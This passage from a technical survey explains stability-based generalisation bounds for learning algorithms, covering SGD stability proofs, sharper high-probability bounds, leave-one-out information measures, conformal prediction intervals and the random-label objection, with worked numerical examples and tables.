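Stability of order 1/√n is common. In the penalised problem above, a larger λ makes training more stable but pulls the parameters further from the best fit. If L = 1 and the best parameters have length 1, the penalty adds at most λ to the risk and instability adds at most 1/(λn). The total is smallest at λ = 1/√n, where ε is also 1/√n. For a support vector machine with inputs of length at most 1, ten thousand examples and λ = 0.01, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is therefore 2.47, which is useless, although the expected gap is at most 0.01.

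*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) explains where the older argument loses a factor of √n. Up to a small error, n times the generalisation gap is a sum of n terms g₁, …, gₙ. The term gᵢ is the population risk of a model trained with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, minus that model's loss on zᵢ. Each term can fluctuate by an amount of order ε√n as the other examples vary. The older argument does not rule out that all n terms rise and fall together, in which case the gap itself would also fluctuate by order ε√n.

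The terms are almost uncorrelated. gⱼ averages to zero when we redraw zⱼ alone, so gᵢ can correlate with gⱼ only through the part of gᵢ that depends on zⱼ. Stability limits that part to 2ε. The same holds with i and j exchanged, so the expected product of two different terms is at most 4ε². The typical size of the gap is therefore of order ε + B/√n.

Turning this into an exponential guarantee, in which the bound grows only with log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, took longer. Feldman and Vondrák obtained a first improvement in 2018 with techniques from differential privacy, and in 2019 they reached the right rate up to logarithmic factors with a recursive argument on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. Bousquet and colleagues replaced the recursion with a short proof. They split the examples into nested blocks, average out one level of blocks at a time, and use the independence of the terms within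 each block. Each of the log₂ n levels contributes the same amount, which leaves a factor of log n. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed that factor by handling all the terms at once.

| Bound | Order at fixed confidence | Order when ε = 1/√n and B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | ε√n + B/√n | constant |
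| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(εB) + B/√n | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε log² n + B/√n | log² n/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues | ε log n + B/√n | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε + B/√n | 1/√n |

With Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's explicit constants, the bound for n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence is about 2.75, slightly worse than the 2002 bound. The improvement is in the rate, since this bound shrinks with more data and the 2002 bound does not. It falls below 1 at about 76,000 examples.

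At moderate confidence, Chebyshev's inequality gives a tighter bound than the exponential one, although it is a cruder method. In this example, Bousquet and colleagues' calculation for the mean square puts the root-mean-square gap at no more than about 0.107, so Chebyshev's inequality limits the gap to 0.48 with 95 per cent probability. The exponential bound is tighter when the allowed probability of failure is very small. With a hundred million examples, ε = 0.0001 and a failure probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of 1.07 and the exponential bound gives 0.13.

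Uniform stability alone cannot improve the rate further. In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructed a deterministic algorithm with bounded loss whose gap is at least a constant times min{B, εp + B√(p/n)} with probability at least e⁻ᵖ, for every p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n. The algorithm monitors a huge number of meaningless features, each a random sign. It uses a feature only if the signs in the sample are lopsided enough to pass an extreme threshold, and it increases the feature's weight so gradually that changing one example has little effect. On rare datasets one feature passes the threshold, and the algorithm relies on a pattern that exists only in the training data.

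The construction typically needs a number of features exponential in n, so it does not represent ordinary training. Still, it shows that a sharper guarantee for a particular optimiser must use something besides ε and B, such as the curvature of the loss.

### Learnability requires that some stable rule exists

Mukherjee and colleagues' result that stability is necessary relied on settings in which learnability and uniform convergence coincide, as they do in supervised classification. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed this restriction. They call a problem learnable if there are a single rule A and a single sequence εₙ → 0 such that, for every data distribution and every n, the expected population risk of A(S) is within εₙ of the lowest possible. Their theorem states that a problem is learnable if and only if there exists a rule with both of these properties:

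- For every distribution, its expected training risk is within a vanishing amount of the expected minimum, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.
- For every dataset, every set of replacements and every test point z, the average (1/n) Σ |Cᵢ(z)| is at most a level that vanishes as n grows.

The stability condition here averages over which example is replaced, so it is weaker than uniform stability, which requires the effect to be small whichever example is replaced. If randomised learning rules are allowed, the theorem holds with uniform stability.

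The theorem doesn't guarantee that every successful learner is stable, or that minimising training risk will work. The rule from the previous section that returns its own training sample is unstable, yet it learns its problem for every distribution. Minimising training risk can fail in one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, where a model is a vector of length at most 1, each data point reveals a random subset of the coordinates (half of them on average), and the loss is the length of the revealed part of the vector. The zero vector has zero loss on every data point. But with ten examples and 1,024 dimensions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one coordinate is hidden in all ten. A unit vector along that coordinate has zero training risk but a population risk of one half. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² makes training stable, and if λ shrinks at a suitable rate, the penalised rule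 learns the problem.

The proof that a stable rule must exist shows how to build one from any rule that learns, though the method is hardly practical. The new rule applies the original to only √n of the n examples and ignores the rest. With n = 10,000, replacing any of the 9,900 ignored examples changes nothing, so the average effect of a replacement is at most 2B/√n, or 0.02B. The new rule also comes close to minimising training risk, but the guaranteed rate depends on how well the original rule does with n^(1/4) examples, which here is ten.

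### How much a model reveals about the missing example

Information theory offers another way to measure the effect of leaving one example out. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, fix n examples, choose an index U uniformly at random, and train on the other n − 1 to obtain parameters W. The leave-one-out conditional mutual information, I(W; U | S), is the amount by which seeing W reduces uncertainty about which example is missing, for someone who already knows all n. It is 0 if W gives no clue and ln n if W identifies the example. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

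|expected gap| ≤ (n/(n − 1)) · E√(I(W; U | S)/2).

The generalisation gap here is for a model trained on n − 1 examples. If the model memorises its training data, it is easy to guess U, which identifies the left-out example, because that is the example the model performs badly on.

For a deterministic algorithm the measure is too sensitive. If each deletion moves the parameters to a different point, even by a billionth, W identifies U exactly. At n = 10,000 the bound is then 2.15. Rammal and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with covariance matrix V to the final parameters. If w₋ᵢ denotes the parameters after training without zᵢ, the information is at most

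ln n − (1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(−½ (w₋ᵢ − w₋ⱼ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (w₋ᵢ − w₋ⱼ)).

When the n models are close together relative to the noise, each inner sum is near n and the expression is near 0. When they are far apart, each inner sum is near 1 and the expression is near ln n.

For SGD, suppose each update moves the parameters by at most b, and the noise has standard deviation s in every direction. Two runs from the same starting point can move apart by at most 2b per step, or 2Tb after T steps. Substituting this distance into the formula limits the gap of the noisy model to (n/(n − 1)) · Tb/s. The factor n/(n − 1) is close to 1, and the bound does not otherwise depend on n, because it covers the worst case in which the runs move in opposite directions at every step, even though they share all but one of their training examples. With 10,000 steps of length at most 0.001, the noise needs a standard deviation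 above 10 before the bound falls below 1, and noise that large could ruin the model.

Converting a bound for the noisy model into one for the original model makes it looser. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and changing one example moves the parameters by at most a, the exchange identity bounds the expected gap by La. In d dimensions, Rammal and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of about 2√(La√d), using the best amount of equal noise in every direction. With L = 1, a = 0.001 and a million parameters, the two bounds are 0.001 and 2, respectively.

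The method works better when it measures information in the model's predictions on all n examples instead of in its parameters, because many changes to a large network's parameters hardly affect its predictions. Rammal and colleagues tested both versions on ResNet-18, an image network that they fine-tuned on photographs of indoor scenes and of pets. Training error was zero, so the generalisation gap equalled the test error, which was 0.339 for the scenes and 0.134 for the pets. The parameter version gave values of 9.65 and 8.51, which are uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The prediction version gave 0.493 and 0.514, which are below 1 but rank the two datasets in the wrong order. These values are also estimates, since the experiment removed only ten examples from each dataset, and they apply to predictions with added noise.

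## Bounding stability by following two SGD runs that differ in one example

Hardt and colleagues proved that SGD is uniformly stable by comparing two runs on training sets that differ in one example and bounding how far apart the runs can drift.

### Pairing the runs

Call the training sets S and S′, and let wₜ and w′ₜ be the parameters after t steps on each. Both runs start from the same w₀ and use the same random choices, so at each step they use the example at the same position in their sets. The distance δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ is therefore 0 until they first use the differing example.

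We can pair the runs in this way because uniform stability compares expected losses, and each expected loss depends on only one run. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the two final models' losses at any test point differ by at most Lδ_T, so SGD is uniformly stable at level L · E δ_T. It remains to bound the expected distance E δ_T.

At step t, the runs use the differing example with probability 1/n, whether SGD samples with replacement or shuffles. Each run then moves by at most ηₜL, where ηₜ is the step size. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, and the distance between them grows by 2ηₜL.

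At all other steps the runs use the same example z, but they compute its gradient at different parameters, so the distance can still change.

### What a shared example does to the distance

Let v and w be the two runs' current parameters, and let g = ∇ℓ(v; z) − ∇ℓ(w; z) be the difference between their gradients. After a step of size η, the runs differ by v − w − ηg.

If we assume only that the loss is β-smooth, the gradient difference g has length at most β‖v − w‖, so the step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηβ. The loss −(β/2)w² reaches this bound. Each step multiplies w by exactly 1 + ηβ, so the distance between two runs on opposite sides of the maximum at w = 0 grows by the same factor.

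If the loss is also convex, the difference in gradients points partly along v − w, and smoothness makes this precise: g·(v − w) ≥ ‖g‖²/β. Expanding the square gives

‖v − w − ηg‖² = ‖v − w‖² − 2η g·(v − w) + η²‖g‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖².

For step sizes up to 2/β, a shared example therefore never increases the distance.

If the loss is γ-strongly convex, the distance shrinks. Subtracting (γ/2)‖w‖² from the loss leaves a convex function φ that is (β − γ)-smooth, and the SGD step becomes

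w − η∇ℓ(w; z) = (1 − ηγ) [w − (η/(1 − ηγ)) ∇φ(w)].

The bracket is a gradient step on a convex function, so it cannot increase the distance if η is at most 2/(β + γ). The whole step therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηγ. Hardt and colleagues' lemma gives only the weaker factor 1 − ηβγ/(β + γ), but their proof of the final bound uses 1 − ηγ. The argument above justifies this stronger factor, so their bound stands. In the coin example, the exact factor is 1 − ηγ = 0.9, while the lemma gives 0.95.

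### The bounds for convex losses

For a convex loss, only the differing example can push the runs apart, which gives

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηₜL/n.

Adding up the steps and multiplying by L shows that SGD is uniformly stable at level

ε = (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ.

The bound grows with the total length of the steps and falls with n.

For a strongly convex loss and a constant step size up to 1/β, the recursion is

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηγ) E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

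The shrinkage ηγ E δₜ balances the new separation 2ηL/n when the expected distance is 2L/(γn). Starting from 0, it never rises above that value, so

ε = 2L²/(γn),

however long training lasts. As with the coin's loss, L is finite only if the parameters stay in a bounded region. Hardt and colleagues ensure this by projecting the parameters back onto a bounded convex set after every step, which cannot increase the distance between two runs. The result agrees with the earlier bound L²/(λn) for an exact minimiser with penalty λ‖w‖², because that penalty makes the objective 2λ-strongly convex. The only difference is that L must now cover the slope of the penalty as well.

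In the coin example, L = 2, β = γ = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 100. The table gives the strongly convex bound before the last simplification, which drops the factor 1 − (1 − ηγ)^T.

| Steps T | Convex bound | Strongly convex bound | True expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.052 | 0.0065 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 8.000 | 0.080 | 0.0100 |

The convex bound keeps growing because it ignores the effect of shared examples, which in this problem shrink any distance between the two runs by 10 per cent at every step. The strongly convex bound is always eight times the true gap because it is too large by a factor of two in three places. First, it allows two tosses to move the same guess 0.4 apart in one step, when the most they can do is 0.2. Second, it leaves out the chance that the fresh toss matches the one it replaces, which happens half the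 time and leaves the runs identical. Third, it multiplies the distance by the steepest possible slope, 2, when the slope at a guess near zero is about 1.

The bound is tight for some convex losses. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, proved the same bound, 2ηL²T/n, for full-batch gradient descent and showed that a linear loss attains it. If each example has the loss Lw or −Lw, replacing one kind with the other changes the average gradient by 2L/n at every step, and the loss has no curvature to bring the runs back together. Chen and colleagues also analysed Nesterov's accelerated method, which converges faster by adding a form of momentum. For quadratic losses, they bounded its stability by 4ηL²T²/n, and a linear loss attains this rate too, so the faster method is less stable.

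To bound the population risk itself, Hardt and colleagues combined their stability bound with a standard result on how fast SGD lowers the training risk. They applied both to the average of the parameters over all steps, which roughly halves the stability bound, since a separation that opens midway through training is absent from half of the averaged parameters. If the best parameters lie within distance D of the start, the expected population risk exceeds the expected minimum training risk by at most

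(DL/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

With DL = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.0077 after one epoch and 0.0065 after ten. Earlier guarantees of this type covered only a single pass. But the nine extra epochs improve the bound only slightly, and they require much smaller steps (0.00031 instead of 0.0026 when D = L = 1), so the total length of the steps rises by only about 20 per cent. One reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published review that people run extra epochs to reduce the training error, and that steps this small might defeat that purpose.

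### Smooth losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a step on an example that both runs share can increase the distance between them by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. At a constant step size with ηβ = 0.01, this factor compounds to about 21,000 over a thousand steps. Hardt and colleagues limit the growth by shrinking the step sizes as c/t and using the delay before SGD first samples the differing example.

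With step sizes c/t, the factors 1 + βc/k from step t to step T multiply to at most (T/t)^(βc). A separation that opens at step 10 of 1,000 can grow a hundredfold if βc = 1, but one that opens at step 500 can only double. Early separations are therefore the dangerous ones, and they are also unlikely. The probability that SGD has used the differing example by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then for any t₀ up to n,

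ε ≤ t₀/n + L · E[δ_T | δ_{t₀} = 0].

The first term charges the maximum possible loss difference for every run that meets the example early. For the other runs, the distance is still 0 at step t₀. From then on, each step adds at most 2cL/(tn) to the expected distance, and later steps can magnify it by up to (T/t)^(βc). Summing over the steps gives

ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) (T/t₀)^(βc).

Raising t₀ increases the first term and reduces the second. The two are roughly in balance at t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1)), and substituting this value gives the full bound:

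ε ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1)).

If L = c = β = 1, with n = 50,000 examples and T = 500,000 steps (ten epochs), then t₀ is 1,000, each term is 0.02, and the bound is 0.04. The bound is this small almost entirely because of the delay. With t₀ = 1, the second term alone would be 20.

If β = 100, the formula gives 8.9, which is vacuous because no loss exceeds 1. The balancing value of t₀ is then about 442,000, far larger than n, so the delay no longer helps. As βc increases, the bound approaches T/n, the number of epochs, so it becomes vacuous once training goes beyond a single pass.

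Smaller steps lower the bound again. With β = 100 and c = 0.01, βc is 1 and the bound is 0.004. But the step sizes then add up to only 0.14 over the ten epochs, so the parameter vector can move no further than that and no loss can change by more than 0.14. The guarantee holds because training hardly changes the parameters. Even with c = 1, the first epoch accounts for 83 per cent of the total step length. A second ICML objection was that practitioners may not use step sizes like these, and Hardt and colleagues used constant ones in their experiments on CIFAR-10. *Stability of SGD* (2021) later tightened the estimate with matching upper and lower bounds, also for steps proportional to 1/t.

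Full-batch gradient descent has no delay, because every step uses every example. *Black-Box Generalization* (2022) bounds the distance between its two runs by

δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σₜ ηₜ Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ₜ₎ (1 + ((n − 1)/n) ηⱼβ).

In the case with β = 1, this is about 20, compared with SGD's bound of 0.04. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in stability. Suppose training starts on a ridge between two valleys, where the average gradient over S is exactly zero. Full-batch descent on S stays there, but if one example is replaced, it moves into a valley. With SGD, the first few examples determine which valley the parameters enter, and the two runs will usually have those examples in common.

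### Weight decay, clipping and dropout

Hardt and colleagues used the same recursion to explain why several common training techniques might help generalisation. One is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. A decay rate of μ reduces the expansion factor from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ), which in principle counteracts the curvature. In the example with β = 100, however, lowering the effective β to 1 would take μ = 99, equivalent to a penalty of 49.5‖w‖², which would dominate a loss between 0 and 1.

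Gradient clipping caps the length of each gradient and so lowers L. Dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training, has a similar effect in the analysis because it shortens the average update. An ICML reviewer doubted both extensions. Some versions of clipping discard any gradient above a threshold. If the gradient is just above the threshold in one run and just below it in the other, only one run moves, so even a shared example can push the runs apart. For dropout, the reviewer pointed out that the proof doesn't specify whether the two runs drop the same units. If not, the runs can separate even before they reach the differing example.

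### Deleting the example instead of replacing it

The factor of 2 in these bounds comes from the step at which each run uses its own version of the differing example. If S′ simply lacks that example, one run moves by at most ηL and the other skips the step. Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, made this argument precise for SGD with shuffling. The run on the smaller set follows the same order with the missing example struck out. For convex losses the distance therefore grows by at most ηL per epoch, and after R epochs no loss differs by more than

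RηL² for deletion, compared with 2RηL² for replacement.

For one epoch of the coin example the two bounds are 0.4 and 0.8.

The halving requires the run on the smaller set to take one fewer step in each epoch. If both runs took the same number of steps, the run without the example would have to use another in its place, and the two runs could again move in opposite directions. The halving also doesn't apply to full-batch descent or exact minimisers, because deleting one example gives all the others slightly more weight. With 99 tails and one head, the fully trained coin guess is −0.98, and either deleting the head or replacing it with a tail moves the guess to −1. Likewise, Lee and Zhang's bounds for penalised minimisers are the same for deletion and replacement if all examples have equally steep losses.

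### Prediction intervals from a single model

Lee and Zhang use the deletion bound to attach a margin of error to each prediction. They start from conformal prediction, which builds intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, even when the model is wrong. To test a candidate value y for a new input x, full conformal prediction adds the pair (x, y) to the training data, retrains, and computes the prediction error on all n + 1 points. It keeps y if the error on the new point is not among the largest 10 per cent. For the true y, all n + 1 points are exchangeable, so the new point's error is equally likely to have any rank, and the method keeps the true y at least 90 per cent of the time.

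The cost is one training run for every candidate value at every new input. Stability provides a way round this. The model f trained on the original n points is what remains after deleting (x, y) from the enlarged set, so its prediction errors differ from the retrained model's by no more than known allowances, τᵢ at training point i and τ at the new point. Lee and Zhang add τᵢ to each training error, take the 90 per cent quantile Q of the results (counting the new point's error as infinite), and use the interval

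f(x) ± (Q + τ).

This interval contains every value that full conformal prediction would have kept, so its coverage is at least as high. An earlier method by Ndiaye uses replacement instead. It trains on the new input with a guessed y and allows for error in the guess. This requires one training run per new input and an allowance twice as large.

Lee and Zhang compared the methods on simulated data with 100 training points and 100 new points, using a linear model. They also included split conformal prediction, which trains on 70 per cent of the data and measures errors on the rest.

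| Method | Training runs | Coverage | Average width | Standard deviation of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal | 100 per candidate value | 0.896 | 3.300 | 0.257 |
| Split conformal | 1 | 0.900 | 3.420 | 0.557 |
| Stability, replacement | 100 | 0.911 | 3.464 | 0.259 |
| Stability, deletion | 1 | 0.906 | 3.405 | 0.259 |

The deletion method was about 80 times faster than the replacement method, and its interval widths varied less than half as much as those of split conformal prediction. The factor of two in the stability bounds is visible in the widths. With 15 epochs, a step size of 0.001 and inputs of length about 1, the allowances are roughly 0.015 for deletion and 0.03 for replacement. Each allowance is counted twice on each side of the interval, so the two methods' widths should differ by about 0.06; the actual difference is 0.059.

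These allowances are small because the step size is tiny and the loss is convex. For non-convex losses, Lee and Zhang's theorem replaces the number of epochs R with the sum κ + κ² + … + κᴿ, where κ is the product of 1 + ηβ over one epoch. With about 400 training points, η = 0.001 and β = 1, this would replace R = 30 with roughly 580,000. Lee and Zhang therefore used the convex formula for small neural networks. Coverage stayed close to 90 per cent on house price and diabetes data, but the formula does not guarantee this for neural networks.

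### Paired runs of neural networks

Hardt and colleagues also ran the paired comparison on real networks. They removed a random example from the training set, then copied the remaining set and replaced one example in the copy with the removed one. They trained one network on each set with the same random seed, measured the distance between the two networks' parameters in each layer every 100 updates, and recorded training and test error once per epoch.

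| Data | Network | Training details |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | Batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers | Constant step size; no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, a larger convolutional network | Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation |
| Penn Treebank, 929,000 words of text | Two-layer recurrent network (LSTM) | Batches of 20; no dropout |

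In their experiments, halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The distance between the paired networks grew more slowly than linearly, although the theory for non-convex losses allows exponential growth. This distance and the generalisation gap tended to rise together. The networks also ended further apart when the substituted example appeared early in training, and this effect was strongest for AlexNet. These findings held to varying degrees across the datasets.

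The slow growth is the clearest evidence that the non-convex bound is pessimistic. The finding about timing supports the idea behind the delay argument. The claim about step size is weaker, because two of the three ICML reviewers couldn't see a linear relationship in the CIFAR-10 plot, and one of them described it as sublinear. The link between distance and gap is also hard to interpret, because both increase during training and would rise together even if neither affected the other. The paired runs measured the distance between their parameters, and the gap came from an ordinary test set, so the experiment didn't measure how the substitution changed the loss on any example.

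In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment that changed the parameters instead of the data. They trained two copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with identical batches and augmentations, and slightly altered one copy. Changing a single weight at the start sent the copies to different solutions, with a region of higher training loss on the straight line between them. The same change made 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect. As in the earlier experiments, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training.

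The distance curves were also nearly the same for all sizes of perturbation. Even tiny differences seem to grow quickly at first and then level off. If a shared example simply multiplied the distance by some factor, a perturbation a hundred times larger would instead produce a separation a hundred times larger. The final distance between paired runs is a poor measure of how much one example matters, because altering one weight can separate the networks just as far.

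The proof also loses information at its first step. Uniform stability concerns the difference between two expected losses, while L · E δ_T bounds the expected absolute difference in loss between paired runs. If replacing an example leads to a network that does better on a given test point for some random seeds and worse for others, those changes can cancel in the expected losses, but they all add to E δ_T.

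## Weaker assumptions, lower bounds and the random-label objection

The bounds for paired SGD runs depend on the step sizes, the number of steps, n, and the constants L and β, which must hold for every parameter vector and every example. If L and β cover all possible labels, the bound is the same whether the labels are right or wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, their networks still fitted the training set. No classifier can predict random labels from ten classes with more than 10 per cent accuracy on average, so the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points. With the true labels, the network described earlier had a gap of 14 points. A valid bound that takes the same value in both cases must therefore be at least 0.9, more than six times the gap with true labels. Random labels did take longer to fit, but only by a small factor,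 so a bound that grows with the number of steps differs little between the two cases.

The objection applies to uniform stability itself, not only to Hardt and colleagues' estimate of it. Uniform stability at level ε limits the expected gap to ε under every data distribution, including one with random labels. A training procedure that can fit random labels must therefore have a large ε, however precisely we calculate it. The earlier bound of 0.04 for ten epochs with L = c = β = 1 is valid, but it implies that SGD with those settings cannot bring the training risk on random labels more than 0.04 below the population risk, on average.

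The random-label objection does not apply to the averaged kinds of stability, because they are defined for one distribution at a time. By the exchange identity, on-average stability is large for random labels and small for true ones exactly when the same holds for the generalisation gap. But a useful bound on on-average stability must contain some quantity that differs between random and true labels.

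### What the failure of uniform convergence implies for stability

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* made a related criticism of bounds that hold for all models in a class at once. In some problems, even when the class is restricted to the models that training typically returns, such a bound is close to 1 although the test error is close to 0. They also found that several published bounds for networks increased with the size of the training set.

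A simplified version of their linear example shows how this happens. Each input consists of a weak signal, the label y = ±1 times √0.005, followed by a 10,000-dimensional random noise vector of length about 1. One full-batch gradient step from zero on the loss −y w·x gives, up to scale, w = Σ yᵢxᵢ. With n = 100, the score y w·x on a fresh example is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from the noise, so the model is almost always right. On a training example the score is about 1.5, because that example's own noise adds 1. If the noise in every training example is reversed while the signals and labels stay the same, the new dataset is as probable as the old one, but the model's score on each of its examples is about −0.5, and every prediction is wrong. A bound that covers typical models and typical datasets together must also hold for this pairing.

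Stability compares models whose training sets share all but one example, so it does not involve such a pairing. Here, deleting a training example lowers the model's score on it from 1.5 to about 0.5. The prediction is still correct, so the leave-one-out error is almost zero, like the true error.

### Risk and curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound on-average stability for a given distribution and a given starting point w₀. They analyse a single pass over shuffled data. Each example is then fresh when SGD reaches it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. The population risk can fall by at most R(w₀) − R*, where R* is its lowest possible value, and this limits the average length of the gradients along the way. For convex losses and steps c/√t of at most 1/β,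 the stability level is of order

√(c(R(w₀) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cs√T/n,

where s² is an upper limit on the total variance of the per-example gradients. After a full pass, the first term is of order n^(−3/4) and the second of order 1/√n. A good starting point therefore improves the rate only if the gradients vary little between examples.

For non-convex losses between 0 and 1 and steps c/t, the result resembles Hardt and colleagues' formula, with two changes. The expected final risk multiplies T, and a quantity κ replaces β. Up to logarithms, κ is the smaller of β and

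E‖∇²ℓ(w₀; z)‖ + ρ(cs + √(c(R(w₀) − R*))),

where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. If the Hessian changes slowly and the parameters do not travel far, the curvature along the whole run stays close to the curvature at the start. Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using the bound to choose among pretrained models as starting points. In the convex case this means choosing the one with the lowest training risk on the new task.

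Neither theorem covers the random-label experiments, which trained on the data for many passes. From the second pass on, the examples are no longer fresh, and following their gradients need not reduce the population risk. *Stability of SGD* gives a version for longer training, with a bound of order T^(κc)/n^(1+κc). But this version uses Kuzborskij and Lampert's curvature lemma, whose proof relies on fresh examples, so it needs a further argument.

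### Training risk in place of the Lipschitz constant

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, allow repeated passes and drop the Lipschitz assumption for smooth losses. They use the fact that a smooth loss which never goes below zero cannot be steep where it is low. A gradient step of size 1/β lowers such a loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2β), and the result is still at least zero, so

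‖∇ℓ(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β ℓ(w; z).

When SGD reaches the differing example, each run moves by η times a gradient, whose length now depends on the current loss and not on L. Averaging over which example differs turns these individual losses into the training risk. If the losses are convex and the steps are at most 2/β, the average distance between the models after T steps is at most

(2√(2β)/n) Σ ηₜ E√R_S(wₜ).

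To bound the gap without L, Lei and Ying need the average squared distance d², the quantity in the second form of on-average model stability. It satisfies

d² ≤ (8eβ(1 + T/n)/n) Σ ηₜ² E R_S(wₜ),

and combining the exchange identity with smoothness gives

expected gap ≤ √(2β E R_S(w)) · d + (β/2)d².

The bound depends on the training risk both along the optimisation path and at the final model. In a convex problem, the bound therefore depends on the labels. If they are random, the training risk stays high for longer and its sum over the path is larger.

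With about n steps of size c/√T, the expected population risk exceeds R* by at most order (1 + R*)/√n. If R* = 0, a constant step size of at most 1/(2β) improves the rate to 1/n, while the Lipschitz argument still gives only 1/√n. Both rates are for an average of the parameters over the run. The condition R* = 0 means that some parameter vector predicts perfectly, which label noise rules out.

When the risk is not low, the new bound can be worse than the old one. For the coin after one step, the new bound is 0.034, the Lipschitz argument gives 0.008, and the true gap is 0.001. The two runs have only a 1 in 100 chance of having separated by then, and squaring gives more weight to rare separations, so the root-mean-square distance is ten times the mean distance.

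Lei and Ying also relax the convexity assumption. If the average loss over the training set is convex but some individual losses are not, a Lipschitz version of their argument still gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. If the average loss is not convex either, the problem of exponential growth returns.

For linear models, *Stability of SGD* gives an average stability bound of order 1/n that does not grow with the number of steps, provided the inputs are well spread out over the directions they occupy. The penalty on large parameters can be as small as order 1/n⁴, but the step size can be at most a constant multiple of the penalty. With 1,000 examples and the smallest penalty, the step size would have to be of order 10⁻¹² or smaller.

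### Separable data

For some losses the slope falls in proportion to the loss itself, which is faster than the square root that smoothness guarantees. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), standard for two-class problems, is one of them: if the inputs have length at most 1, its gradient is never longer than its value. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, apply this to linear classifiers when a unit vector separates the two classes with margin m, meaning that y w·x ≥ m for every possible example. Deleting an example then moves the final parameters of full-batch gradient descent by an average of at most

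(η/n) Σ R_S(wₜ).

On separable data, training reduces the risk so quickly that this sum grows only like ln²T/m². The gap after T steps is therefore at most about 4 ln²T/(m²n). With m = 0.5, n = 50,000 and a million steps of size ½, this bound is 0.06, while the older bound 2ηL²T/n is 20. Schliserman and Koren prove the same rate, up to constants, for SGD with its parameters averaged over the run.

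The margin also distinguishes real patterns from arbitrary labels. Suppose there are N possible inputs, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another, each with a fixed but arbitrary label. A linear classifier can fit them all, but the largest possible margin is 1/√N. The bound is then 4(N/n) ln²T, which is vacuous unless the sample is many times larger than the number of possible inputs. This is appropriate, because the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the other inputs.

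An older explanation for the same problem is that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns, very slowly, towards the separating direction with the largest margin. The stability bound applies long before gradient descent gets close to that direction. The two arguments give similar rates for the logistic loss, but not for losses that decay like a power of the margin. If the loss decays like 1/x, where x is the margin, Schliserman and Koren's bound is of order n^(−1/3) after n steps, whereas the margin argument for unlimited training gives no useful guarantee. For such losses, stopping early can improve the guarantee.

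### Extensions to particular networks

The loss of a very wide network is nearly convex near its starting point. Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, use this for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and squared loss, where training changes only the weights into the hidden layer. The most negative curvature during training is of order 1/√width times the distance the parameters have travelled, so a wide enough layer limits how much shared examples can push two runs apart. The width must be at least of order (ηT)³, compared with (ηT)⁵ in earlier work on full-batch descent.

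If a network with the lowest risk lies within a fixed distance of the initial weights, SGD reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n in about n steps, or 1/n if that network has zero risk. The required width is of order n^(3/2) for the first rate and n³ for the second. For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, these widths are about 11 million and 10¹⁴ hidden units.

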